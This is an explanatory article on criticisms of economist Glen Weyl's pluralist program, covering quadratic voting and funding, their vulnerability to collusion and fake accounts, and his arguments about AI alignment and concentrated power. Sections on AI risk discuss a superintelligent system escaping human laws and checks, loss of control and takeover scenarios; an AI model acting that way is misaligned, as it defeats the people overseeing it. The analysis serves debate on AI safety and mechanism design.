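# Criticisms of Glen Weyl's pluralist program and his replies

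## What has Weyl proposed, and how have his views changed?

Glen Weyl is an American economist at Microsoft Research who designs voting systems, markets and digital tools meant to help people with different loyalties work together. He opposes leaving large decisions to experts, companies or machines. He calls this philosophy pluralism, and the technology he wants to build on it Plurality. Critics say that he dismisses the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, that the voting and funding rules he invented break down when people cheat or act together, and that his program is too vague to carry out.

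Weyl has since revised many of the positions these critics attack, and some of the harshest criticism is his own. This section therefore covers his work in chronological order.

### Radical Markets and quadratic voting

Weyl became known outside economics in 2018 with *Radical Markets*, which he wrote with the law professor Eric Posner. By then he had already moved from socialism to libertarianism and beyond, as he recounted in Conversations with Tyler's *Glen Weyl on Fighting COVID-19 and the Role of the Academic Expert* (2020). *Radical Markets* came out of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules, such as auctions and voting systems, to produce good outcomes from self-interested choices.

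Posner and Weyl proposed that owners should name a price for their property, pay tax on that price, and be required to sell to anyone who offered it. They wanted individual citizens to have the right to sponsor migrants, regulators to use antitrust law against the market power of employers and big investors, and technology companies to pay people for their data. They also proposed quadratic voting for collective decisions.

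Under quadratic voting, a person may cast several votes on one issue, but n votes use n² credits. RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl started to develop the book's ideas, describes the usual version in *Quadratic Voting*. Voters receive a budget of "voice credits" and divide it among the ballot questions as they like.

| Votes on an issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
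| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |

The rule lets voters express how much they care as well as which side they are on. Selling votes at a flat price would not do this. Suppose an issue matters twice as much to one voter as to another, so that the first ought to have twice the say. As The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) points out, at a flat $3 a vote the keener voter might buy quite a few and the other none. The rule's rising prices keep votes in proportion to concern. A voter who values each vote at $8 buys the first for $1, the second for $3, the third for $5 and the fourth for $7, then stops because the fifth would cost $9. A voter who values each vote at $4 buys two, half as many.

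If n votes cost n², the marginal cost of a vote is 2n. A voter who values one more vote at v keeps buying until 2n = v and ends up with v/2 votes, which is always proportional to v. If n votes cost n³ instead, the voter stops where 3n² = v, so someone who cares four times as much casts only twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, state that no other cost rule makes votes proportional to v as the quadratic rule does.

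But they require that a vote's value to each voter be proportional to what that voter would gain from changing the outcome. That value is the gain multiplied by the chance that the vote decides the matter, so all voters have to see roughly the same chance. Someone who greatly overestimates that chance will buy too many votes.

When people vote with credits instead of dollars, the more votes they buy on one issue, the fewer they can buy on others. In a town of 100 voters, 60 might mildly prefer a car park to the existing garden, while 40 badly want to keep the garden. Under one person, one vote, the car park wins. If each of the 60 spends 1 credit for 1 vote and each of the 40 spends 4 credits for 2 votes, the garden wins by 80 votes to 60. The rule also favors broad support, since one credit from each of a thousand people counts as much as a million credits from one person.

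Weyl soon applied the same mathematics to funding, working with Zoë Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Under their rule, called quadratic funding, a sponsor subsidizes shared projects using a formula that favors many small contributions over a few large ones.

### The turn against technocracy

In August 2019 Weyl published *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, an attack on the intellectual world he came from. Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as the view that most of governance and policy should be left to experts trained in formal methods of optimizing social outcomes. Technocrats, as he describes them, may accept that the public has the last word, but they want it to judge only final results. Until then, ordinary people may contribute little more than votes, bets or "likes".

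Weyl argues against this first on the grounds that models simplify and so always leave something out. He adds that experts come from a narrow slice of society and tend to miss what doesn't affect people like themselves. And if outsiders may object only once the results are in, nobody corrects the design until the damage is done. His historical examples include the Soviet famine in Ukraine, where Stalin's circle treated early warnings as enemy manipulation, and the "shock therapy" of the 1990s, when a handful of Harvard advisers chose how Eastern European states would privatize their economies. Closer to his own field, he complains that radio spectrum auctions paid large sums to bidders who could coordinate to game them, often market designers friendly with the people who wrote the rules.

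Weyl's sharpest point is that experts write papers, argue in seminars and talk to each other, rather than settle their own disagreements by counting clicks. He takes this as a tacit admission that narrow channels such as clicks lose information, which makes it odd to offer the public no richer way to express their views.

He continued to support mechanisms, but he asked designers to accept some loss of theoretical perfection in exchange for "legibility", meaning that people outside the profession can understand a system well enough to criticize and rework it. His everyday example is a property website with posted prices, which anyone can follow, unlike the elaborate auctions that economists design for spectrum.

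Weyl then named the groups that worried him, including his own field of mechanism design. Most of the others had ties to the rationalist community, the online movement that formed around the early blogging of Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They included effective altruism, which uses evidence and estimates to choose how to do the most good, and work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought the alignment work repeated the technocrats' mistake. At the end he wrote that he could easily add much of *Radical Markets* to the list.

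The 2019 essay is mostly about attitude. Sixteen months later, in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) criticized the theory. He argued that economists picture the world as isolated individuals at one end and a single planner, which he labels "The State", at the other, leaving out families, churches, unions and cities. He called this outlook ALONE, for "Atomistic Liberalism and Objectivist Naïve Epistemology", and said it was a flaw throughout *Radical Markets*.

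The central technical complaint is that the book's mathematics contradicts its motive. Posner and Weyl wanted better rules because people create so much more value together than they could separately. But the proofs behind their mechanisms assume quasi-linear utility, which means that each participant cares only about the decision at hand and how much money they end up with. A person's welfare is v + m, where v is the value of the decision to that person and m is their own money. This is wrong for people who share a great deal, because they also care about each other's money. A couple is the extreme case, since a dollar for one partner is worth nearly a dollar to the other, but the same is true to a lesser degree of neighbors and colleagues.

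Weyl gives the example of an art auction with four bidders: two colleagues who collect art and share an office, a public gallery in their city to which both donate, and the government of a poor country that wants the work returned. Either colleague would be nearly as happy for the other to win and hang the picture in the office, and both would be glad to see the gallery get it cheaply. The foreign government has no such ties to the other bidders, so the four do not compete on equal terms, although the textbook account assumes they do. A fair mechanism would need information about these ties. On Weyl's revised view, its main task is to overcome favoritism toward one's own group, and individual selfishness is a lesser problem.

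He criticized the book's proposals on this basis. He argued that the property tax would send its revenue to something like a global super-state, which would return it to individuals, although companies, nations and other collective bodies hold most wealth. The visa scheme treated migration as a contract between two people and overlooked the communities where migrants would live. He also conceded that tight cliques could dominate the result under quadratic voting.

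The later essay does more damage to the book than the 2019 essay, whose complaints about elites a reader may dismiss as unfair. The later argument comes from within economics and removes a premise that the claims of near-perfect efficiency need. Weyl still called many of the book's ideas fundamental advances and knew of no large-scale harm from their use, but he expected serious failures as their use spread unless people pointed out the weak spots first.

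### Pluralism and Plurality

In *Why I Am a Pluralist* (February 2022), Weyl defined pluralism as a social philosophy that acknowledges many different social and cultural groups and tries to help them thrive and work together.

Institutional pluralism, which concerns power, holds that groups matter in themselves, not only as vehicles for their members' interests, and that no single group, whether the nation or humanity as a whole, should stand at the center. Examples include the US Senate, which gives states weight regardless of population, and the arrangements by which Belgium and Switzerland balance power between language communities. Weyl wants institutions to recognize more kinds of groups, whereas many liberals regard such arrangements as embarrassing leftovers and would prefer a plain count of individual votes.

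With epistemic pluralism, which concerns knowledge, Weyl again criticizes technocracy. He denies that any single rational method can identify the best way to order society. He points to universities, where economists start from scarce private goods and individual choice while sociologists start from collective goods and shared meanings. Attempts to merge fields usually add a new one and leave the old ones in place, as when statistics and computer science produced data science.

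Weyl added qualifications to distinguish his views from those of conservatives, who have long defended groups against the individual, and relativists, who have long denied that there is one truth. He holds that the set of groups should change over time, that groups must answer to their members, and that they should seek rough agreement on common goals instead of merely leaving one another alone.

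Weyl uses the separate word Plurality to make a claim about technology. He thinks the two most prominent directions in computing rest on political assumptions that are often unstated. He describes the dominant vision of AI as centralizing, because it aims at one general intelligence that would replace the messy cooperation of many. He thinks Web3, the movement to rebuild online life on blockchains, has the opposite fault, because its enthusiasts imagine "sovereign individuals" who trade freely and owe little to any institution. Both visions leave out the groups between the individual and the whole, the same gap he had found in his own book.

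The 2024 book *Plurality* builds on that contrast. Weyl wrote it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and many volunteer contributors, who drafted it in public and gave up the copyright. Weyl and Tang present their program as a path between "techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance". They disagree with libertarians because they think freedom depends on shared institutions that markets alone will not supply, and with technocrats because they think people should help design the systems they live under.

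Taiwan is their main evidence that this can work. In 2014 protesters against a trade deal with China occupied the legislature for three weeks, and civic-minded programmers helped to calm the crisis with online tools. Taiwan's consultation platform later adopted Pol.is, which sorts participants into clusters of opinion and looks for statements that win support across clusters. Such software gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, which a simple vote count cannot do.

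Weyl has since applied the program to social media and to AI. Microsoft's *News & features* describes a proposal by Weyl and his coauthors for platforms that would show users which communities accept a post. It also records a debate between Weyl and Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic writer, over whether a "CEO dictator" should rule the United States.

Weyl's latest major work, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, July 2026), calls for "reverse alignment", which means rebuilding institutions, skills and laws so that societies can absorb AI safely. It lists twelve areas for large investment, from identity systems and privacy to courts, schools and retraining. It keeps the quadratic idea only as one possible way to distribute research grants. According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, the founding coalition had 27 experts by late August, when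 Weyl presented the plan at an online event.

As of autumn 2026, Weyl's Microsoft staff profile lists him as founder and research lead of the company's Plural Technology Collaboratory. He also chairs the Plurality Institute and co-chairs the Faith, Family and Technology Network. His role at the network fits a worry he voiced in December 2020, that technocratic readings of *Radical Markets* had frightened off religious conservatives he wanted as allies.

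### The critics

The economist David Levine reviewed *Radical Markets* for the *Journal of Economic Literature* (Levine 2020, *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*). He thought its plan for overlapping corporate ownership was reasonably well worked out, but concluded that most of the book applies mechanisms built for narrow purposes to problems they do not suit.

Robin Hanson, also an economist and a founding figure of the rationalist community, responded to an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast in which Weyl used him as an example of three views Weyl disliked. Hanson replied that he held none of them and had long urged people to test new institutions in small trials first. He also remarked in passing that quadratic voting looked vulnerable to collusion.

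Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, criticized the technocracy essay at the end of January 2021 in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Weyl of caricaturing rationalists and of using one word for several separate questions. He also observed that some of the people Weyl criticizes as technocrats do not fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who remade New York, had no formal training in planning, and nobody chose the Soviet leadership on merit. The objection is fair in those cases but weaker for the Harvard advisers and the designers of spectrum auctions, who fit the definition well.

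Within days, Alexander published Weyl's reply on his own blog in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. Weyl conceded that he had not studied the rationalists closely and had got some of their beliefs wrong. He denied that he opposed mechanisms, having spent his career designing them, and described his original essay as self-criticism as much as anything else. He added that if it answered anyone directly, it was Levine. Levine's review appeared in print only after the essay, so Weyl presumably had an earlier version in mind.

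Buterin is the hardest critic to place because he is also a collaborator. He helped invent quadratic funding, then worked on fixes for it, and he endorsed *Plurality* on the book's website. In August 2024 he examined the book's philosophy at length in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*. Like Weyl, he starts from the view that public goods matter more than they used to, and at larger scales, and that people who value freedom and democracy have so far treated them as awkward exceptions to their principles.

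## Does his pluralism dismiss catastrophic AI risk?

Critics who say that Weyl dismisses catastrophic AI risk could mean that he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, that he rejects AI alignment as a way to prevent one, or that he worries more about a few people controlling AI than about everyone losing control of it. He does reject alignment as he understands its researchers to have framed it, and he puts concentrated power first. There is much less evidence that he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and the best-known dispute about how likely he thinks catastrophes are was over pandemics.

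### How likely does he think a catastrophe is?

In his 2019 technocracy essay, Weyl complained that effective altruists had until recently aimed much of their analysis and money at "extremely unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks". His examples were aliens, asteroids and biological disasters. He discussed AI separately. He described the alignment problem as a great danger that powerful AIs will run out of control while pursuing a goal that leaves out part of what their designers wanted, and he gave no sign of doubting this. He even feared that alignment researchers would unintentionally become a main source of unfriendly AI.

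But Weyl dismissed biological risk, without trying to estimate it, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that while Weyl was mocking the concern, the philosopher Toby Ord was trying to estimate the likelihood and severity of every kind of disaster, and was warning that diseases from bats could cause catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy, a leading effective altruist funder, spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. Alexander conceded that nobody could calculate the toll of a pandemic that hadn't happened, but said even a weak attempt produced numbers too big to ignore.

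This is a single case, and an AI takeover, unlike a pandemic, has no precedent. It still counts against Weyl, because the formal methods he distrusted revealed something he missed when he relied on his own judgment.

Weyl's second complaint about priorities was that effective altruists had long looked down on political work as lacking rigor. He thought their own research increasingly pointed to human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change and totalitarian rule, that needed political remedies. Alexander replied that effective altruists had always counted totalitarianism among the threats to the long-term future, but mostly worked on other threats that seemed more neglected and easier to reduce. Their disagreement here is mainly about what outsiders can usefully do, with little dispute over how likely these dangers are.

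In the response that Alexander published, Weyl made his concession about the rationalists but also complained that parts of Alexander's post confirmed his worries. On the pandemic, he pointed to Taiwan, which he thought had handled the virus better than any other country. Tang, who helped lead that effort, had spent time around the rationalist movement in Silicon Valley, recoiled from it, and moved back to Taiwan. Weyl also mentioned a US response plan he had worked on with Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard.

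Taiwan is a good example of a democracy coping with a disaster after it arrives. But Alexander's point was about who foresaw the disaster and paid to prepare for it, and Weyl doesn't address that in his response.

### Why he thinks alignment is the wrong problem

Weyl argues that experts' models always leave something out, and his case against alignment applies this argument to machines. He sees an AI, even a well-meant one, as a formal system that a narrow group builds around its own idea of the good. If some of what matters can never be put into that group's language, then alignment is, in his words, "inherently insoluble on the terms in which it has been posed".

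That conclusion follows only if alignment means writing the whole of human good into a machine in advance. Much alignment work starts from the worry that nobody can do this. Weyl retells the field's standard story, in which a machine built to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. The moral is that people always leave things out when they specify a goal. In response, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want and keep checking with them. A more modest response is to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, which doesn't require a complete theory of the good.

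Weyl's picture of AI, in which developers write out a definition of the good and install it, is also out of date. Companies now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust the models' behavior. But part of his argument still holds, because a small staff chooses which behavior to reward, and somebody has to decide whose corrections a correctable machine should obey.

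Weyl compares AI alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", the problem of making sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Most supporters of democracy would reject this problem because it assumes that they must have a dictator. They would try to avoid dictatorship altogether, and would judge how friendly a dictator was mainly by how much power the dictator gave away. Weyl thinks people should likewise build institutions that stop any small group of people or machines from holding hugely disproportionate power. He expects these to be much the same institutions that restrain big business and the state.

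The analogy to dictatorship works well against someone who plans to put a single benevolent AI in charge of the world, but less well against someone who expects such a system to arrive whether or not the public wants it. Dictators also depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can stop obeying. Courts, unions and elections all rely on that dependence. An AI that could act without human help would not have the same weakness.

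Weyl also proposes that AI be legible, so that the people who deal with a system know its goals and how it tends to fail. He notes that researchers in human-computer interaction already work toward this, and that even some AI researchers accept less efficient robots if people can understand them.

Alexander did not engage with any of this. He called the AI section much worse than the rest of the essay and said it would be kinder to pass over it. AI-risk writers have rarely answered Weyl directly since then. The most specific reply, *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, predates Alexander's. It was posted in April 2020 or earlier on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum. The post is friendly to Weyl and agrees with much of what he wrote about institutions, but it disputes nearly every step of the AI passage.

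Weyl had warned against aligning AI with the goals of its creators or of the rationalists. The post replies that Yudkowsky's early proposal was for AI to follow what humankind as a whole would want on reflection. Weyl also claimed that ordinary checks on power would restrain an AI. The post replies that a superintelligent system able to build advanced nanotechnology would not need to follow human laws. This is the most serious objection to the dictator analogy, and Weyl's only answer in his essay is the hope that nobody builds such a system.

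The two sides are more evenly matched on legibility. The post is right that alignment researchers already wanted to see inside their systems, so Weyl was wrong to call that aim largely alien to them. But the post also claims that legibility becomes unnecessary once somebody solves alignment, because a machine's goals will then be the ones people gave it. Nobody could tell that alignment had been solved without some way to inspect the machine. Weyl also wants the public, not just specialists, to understand these systems well enough to object to them.

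The post calls Weyl's movement potentially very valuable if human-level AI is far off or develops slowly, but its author was preparing for such AI to arrive soon and develop quickly. Much of the disagreement stems from this difference. Institutions take years to build, and Weyl's alternative depends on having that time more than a technical fix would.

### Concentrated power and loss of control

Weyl said little about AI in his response to Alexander, but he referred readers to "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology", a 2020 *Wired* essay he had written with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He also promised a paper with the researcher Divya Siddarth, which appeared in December 2021 with five more coauthors as *How AI Fails Us*. In it, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) attack "actually existing AI", their term for the program the leading laboratories are pursuing. They think these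 laboratories judge machines by comparing them with people, favor machines that work without people, and as a result put money and decisions in very few hands. They cite Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They estimate that the Soviet planning agency directed roughly as much investment per employee in 1975.

The paper's main safety argument rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes it hard. For instance, social media companies maximized clicks and viewing time and ended up spreading outrage. Siddarth and colleagues argue that this problem is worst in systems that pursue ambitious goals on their own with few limits on time or scope, and that the laboratories are trying to build such systems while calling them the greatest long-term danger. They would prefer limited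 systems that stay in constant contact with the people and organizations around them, and so have less room to go badly wrong.

This is a better argument than the one in the 2019 essay, because it gives a reason why some kinds of AI would be more dangerous than others. Many alignment researchers would accept it but ask what happens when somebody builds the dangerous kind anyway. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval will often move faster than one that doesn't, so competition gives companies a reason to exceed the limits that the paper recommends. Siddarth and colleagues know about this worry, but they complain that people who work on safety fall into a defensive posture, always trying to contain forces that an unscrupulous actor may release. Their description of the mood may be fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk that such an actor will appear.

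The paper also claims that intelligence belongs mainly to societies and cultures and only secondarily to individuals. It treats this as an objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. It is hard to see why, since a system may owe all its abilities to a network of people and still pursue ends that harm them, as the Soviet planners in Weyl's own examples did.

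The tone toward AI safety researchers is warmer than in 2019. Siddarth and colleagues consider them partial allies who work on real problems and help expose the flaws of the dominant program, and they credit Russell for his proposal. But they don't think safety work can repair the program from within, and they compare the attempt to diversifying the aristocracy of prerevolutionary France.

Weyl's clearest treatment of which danger comes first is *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024), which describes two threats, collapse and singularity. Collapse means that cheap deception and surveillance wreck things democracies rely on, such as knowing who is a citizen, keeping private matters private and agreeing on some facts. Singularity means that a single will comes to dominate everyone else, whether it belongs to a class of engineers, a group of companies, an authoritarian state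 or a self-aware machine.

Allen and Weyl treat loss of control to machines as one form of concentrated power, and they see no real difference between a future under a small uniform elite and a future under machines that reproduce themselves. That is reasonable from the standpoint of self-government, since ordinary people decide nothing in either case. But the difference is large for anyone trying to prevent the outcome. A human elite needs food, workers and a livable planet, and it can split, lose its nerve or die. People have overthrown elites many times. Nobody knows whether any of this would hold for machines, and the worst case under machines is human extinction, which few elites would want. The strongest ground for saying that Weyl underrates catastrophic risk is that he groups it with dangers that call for different remedies.

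In the essay, Allen and Weyl hope to use AI itself to strengthen democratic control. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used Pol.is to gather public views on the written principles that guide the model. They report that this reduced bias against people with disabilities. The problem with such exercises as a remedy is that, although they can change what a company asks of its model, they can't show that a much more capable model would do what the company asked.

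Allen and Weyl also oppose slowing AI development to buy time, arguing that it would give authoritarian states a technical advantage and so concentrate power after all. This is in tension with the dictator analogy, which implies that people should refuse to create an overwhelming AI in the first place. If democracies can't slow down, something else has to prevent the race from producing such an AI.

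By November 2025 Weyl was speaking about the AI race differently. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he told an audience at Harvard it hardly matters whether East or West wins, because in a race to smash into a wall the winner is whoever swerves at the end. He may mean that countries should change the kind of AI they build, which would fit with his reluctance to slow down, but the remark at least suggests that he thinks the current course is dangerous.

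His main claim in the talk was that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things no individual can. He gave the example of Kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers learn enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it. Digital systems should extend such collectives, he said, and become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. A month later, Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) reported the same view, with markets added to the list.

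Calling a corporation superintelligent is a useful reminder that people have already lived with things more capable than themselves. Some of that experience is terrible, as Weyl's own history of technocratic disasters shows. Corporations also run on human staff at human speed, which is a large part of why other institutions can keep up with them. Weyl's point about feedback is better, and it makes it hard to argue that he thinks autonomous AI is harmless. The 2026 plan for "reverse alignment" follows from the same outlook, since it would prepare society for AI while others work on the systems themselves.

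### Would spreading power make AI safer?

Spreading power does not make any single system safer. It may limit the harm one bad system can do, but only if the others can stop it.

Suppose each AI system has a 1 percent chance of going disastrously wrong in a given year. If one such failure is enough for a catastrophe, a world with 20 independent systems faces a yearly risk of about 18 percent, compared with 1 percent for a world with one. If a catastrophe requires most of the 20 to fail together, and they fail independently, the risk almost vanishes. Whether Weyl's approach looks reckless or wise therefore depends on how many systems must fail to cause a catastrophe. Real systems are unlikely to be independent, since companies copy each other's methods and many products run on the same few models.

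Allen and Weyl accept part of this. They say that releasing powerful models openly is the simplest way to prevent concentration of power, but that it would speed up collapse by giving everyone the means to deceive. One careless or hostile user of an unrestricted model could also do a lot of damage in other ways, however evenly power was shared.

Buterin raises a different difficulty in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, which is that power might not stay dispersed if technology improves faster than exponentially. When two companies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead, but under super-exponential growth its percentage lead grows. To illustrate, if each company's growth rate equals its current capability x, then x′ = x², and a company that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) by time t.

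| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's capability relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

This formula shows how a small lead can stay small for most of the race and then become overwhelming near the end, though no real company will follow it for long, because it soon reaches infinity. Buterin's essay makes the point about technology in general, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast he applied it to AI. There he added a worse case, in which one developer makes a sudden leap, perhaps through nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing power, and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else can.

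He nevertheless thinks that Plurality can cope with very fast growth. He concedes that the Industrial Revolution destroyed older forms of pluralism, such as guilds and extended family networks, because they had no defense against economies of scale, but he argues that Plurality has tools designed to provide one. People who build something very powerful would own only part of it, and democratic mechanisms such as quadratic funding would pay for goods that everyone shares. Humanity's total capabilities could then grow very quickly without widening the gap between the strongest actor and the rest.

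This is a sensible answer for a fast but gradual rise in which governments stay stronger than the companies they regulate, but it is much weaker for a sudden leap. The ownership rules would already have to be in force in every country where the leap might happen, and somebody would have to enforce them against an actor that had just become more powerful than anyone else. The rules would also settle only who owns a powerful AI, not whether it does what its owners want. The plan also relies on quadratic funding, and Buterin himself warns that two colluding participants can extract unlimited money from that mechanism.

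## Can quadratic voting and funding withstand collusion and fraud?

Quadratic voting and quadratic funding favor broad support, so anyone who can make a little support look widespread gains influence for fewer credits or less money. A voter who wants 10 votes on an issue spends 100 credits, while ten people who cast one vote each spend 10 credits between them. One person posing as those ten voters with ten accounts therefore saves 90 credits. Computer scientists call this fraud a Sybil attack. Collusion produces the same saving with real people who agree to act together.

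Suppose two friends have 100 credits each and care about different causes. If each spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets √100 = 10 votes. If they instead each put 50 credits on each cause, both causes get √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes, for the same total credits. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same trade in a program run by Optimism, a blockchain network, where voters cannot split their tokens among many accounts. In general, n people who share a budget evenly get √n times as many votes as one person spending the whole budget.

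The funding rule is more exposed. In the formula that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, proposed, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and the sponsor pays the difference between that amount and what people gave. A lone donor who gives $100 attracts no subsidy, because (√100)² is $100. If that person instead gives $1 from each of 100 fake accounts, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy.

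Two rich colluders can exploit quadratic funding without fake accounts. If each gives M dollars to a sham project they own, the project receives (2√M)² = 4M, so they get their 2M back and another 2M from the sponsor. Buterin works through this case in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* and bases his warning about unlimited losses on it.

In practice, sponsors have limited money. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, usually sets aside $50,000 to $200,000 for a funding round. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that Gitcoin calculates a raw subsidy for each project, then scales them all to fit the pool. This protects the sponsor, but the attacker now takes money from other projects. The table assumes a $50,000 pool and honest projects with raw subsidies of $190,100.

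| Fake accounts giving $1 each | Sham project's raw subsidy | What it takes from the pool | What honest projects get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $2,475 | $47,525 |
| 1,000 | $999,000 | $42,007 | $7,993 |

Most Gitcoin rounds also cap the share any project can take. Staff or volunteers vet projects by hand, so a thief has to get a sham project approved first.

### What the critics add

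In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, Hanson objects that a bloc has more incentive than a single voter to buy votes, because it is more likely to decide the result, and that quadratic voting lets it keep buying. He first thought that blocs in ordinary elections stop gaining once all their members turn out and know which side they want, but later corrected himself, because those blocs also gain by trading votes across issues, and bigger blocs gain more.

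A reader replied that Hanson had it backwards, because a fake voter is worth even more in an ordinary election than under quadratic voting. Suppose x votes cost xᵖ credits. Splitting a fixed budget among n people then multiplies the votes by n^(1 − 1/p). This multiplier is 1 when p = 1, √n under the quadratic rule (p = 2), and close to n when p is very large. In that last case, a second vote costs more credits than anyone has, so the rule amounts to one person, one vote.

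The reader is right about fake voters, but Hanson was writing about real ones. On a single question, ten people who already agree gain nothing from coordinating in an ordinary election, since each has only one vote. Under quadratic voting with money, ten voters who each value a vote at $2 buy one apiece. If they act as a bloc, each counts the benefit to all ten, values a vote at $20 and buys ten, so the bloc has 100 votes instead of 10.

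Secret ballots are the usual defense against vote buying, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Park and Rivest's *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting* shows that under quadratic voting, officials must also keep secret how much each voter spent, and can't publish the amounts even in an anonymous list. In the paper's example, a briber tells two sympathetic voters to spend exactly $42.13 each, then looks for that unusual amount in the list. The briber reimburses both voters, paying $84.26 for votes that would cost one person $168.52.

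In Park and Rivest's toy solution, voters drop blocks of wax into a container for each candidate, and officials melt the contents before weighing them so that nobody can recover the size of any block. But secrecy doesn't stop friends who trust each other from colluding. Park and Rivest leave collusion unsolved, and they think it's important to deal with it before anyone uses quadratic voting for high-stakes decisions.

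### Weyl's first reply

Weyl's first detailed defense was *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, a 2015 working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2017. The paper models a large population choosing between a proposal and the status quo. Each person places a positive or negative dollar value on the proposal, drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. People buy votes with their own money, and each receives an equal share of what the others paid. The vote is fully efficient if it always picks the side with the greater total value.

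He then supposes that one group colludes perfectly and, in the worst case, that its members are the most extreme voters on one side. For realistic numbers, he uses California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage.

| Threat | Size needed to do serious harm in California |
|---|---|
| Colluders whom nobody suspects and who keep their word | 3 to 7 people |
| Colluders whom nobody suspects but who may cheat each other | Nearly 100 people |
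| Colluders whom the public expects | About 1,000 people |
| One fraudster whom nobody suspects | 12 to 24 identities |
| One fraudster whom the public partly expects | Hundreds of thousands of identities |

Members of a colluding group may cheat on it because each pays for their own votes while the whole group enjoys the result. Public suspicion also makes collusion harder, because people who suspect a conspiracy expect a closer vote and buy more votes themselves, forcing the conspirators to outbid them. Weyl estimates that inefficiency would rise from 0.058 percent to about 0.5 percent if the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage colluded and everyone knew that such a group might exist. He relies on approximations instead of full proofs and is at least 90 percent confident in these results.

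Weyl concedes that in the case in the first row, the rule does hardly better than older mechanisms that two colluders can break. He expects authorities to notice conspiracies and frauds big enough to matter, and compares the rule's robustness to that of ordinary market institutions.

That may be fair for a state referendum with a voter roll and police, but it is much less reassuring online, where opening two dozen accounts is easy. The public's reaction also depends on people paying with money. Voters with a fixed budget of credits can counter a conspiracy only by giving up influence over something else. The model also includes only one conspiracy, in a population of strangers, while real electorates contain many families, unions and churches.

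### Ordinary social life

By December 2020 Weyl had accepted this last criticism, agreeing that treating voters as isolated individuals is "preposterous". He asked whether a couple's credits should be added together before or after taking the square root. If two partners have 50 credits each, counting them separately gives √50 + √50, or 14.1 votes, and counting them as a unit gives √100, or 10. Weyl thinks the right answer for couples, co-workers and members of the same religion almost always lies between the two. He added that much of what people call collusion is just the social life that quadratic voting was supposed to support.

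In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, a summary of their longer paper "Beyond Collusion Resistance", Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that the proof behind quadratic funding fails even for normal people who are only loosely coordinated. They also argue that mathematics can't separate good coordination from bad.

The 2025 Gitcoin study gives an example in which nobody cheats. One project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but that one person has many friends who donate out of sympathy. As the number of friends grows, the second project gets the entire pool, although it does half as much good.

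The argument is convincing about friends and congregations. It doesn't justify creating 100 fake accounts, which a platform can ban without interfering in anyone's social life. But the argument also makes the original problem bigger, because a sponsor that catches every fraudster will still overpay close-knit groups.

### Discounting connected votes

Weyl's later answer is the correlation discount, which gives less weight to people who are closely connected or usually agree. The reasoning is that independent votes tend to cancel out. If 10,000 people voted by tossing coins, the typical margin would be around √10,000 = 100 votes, while a united bloc of 10,000 would move the result by 10,000. In the "⿻ Voting" chapter of *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang conclude that 10,000 independent votes carry as much weight as 100 correlated ones. A full discount would therefore count 10,000 perfectly correlated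 votes as 100, and people with weaker ties would be discounted less.

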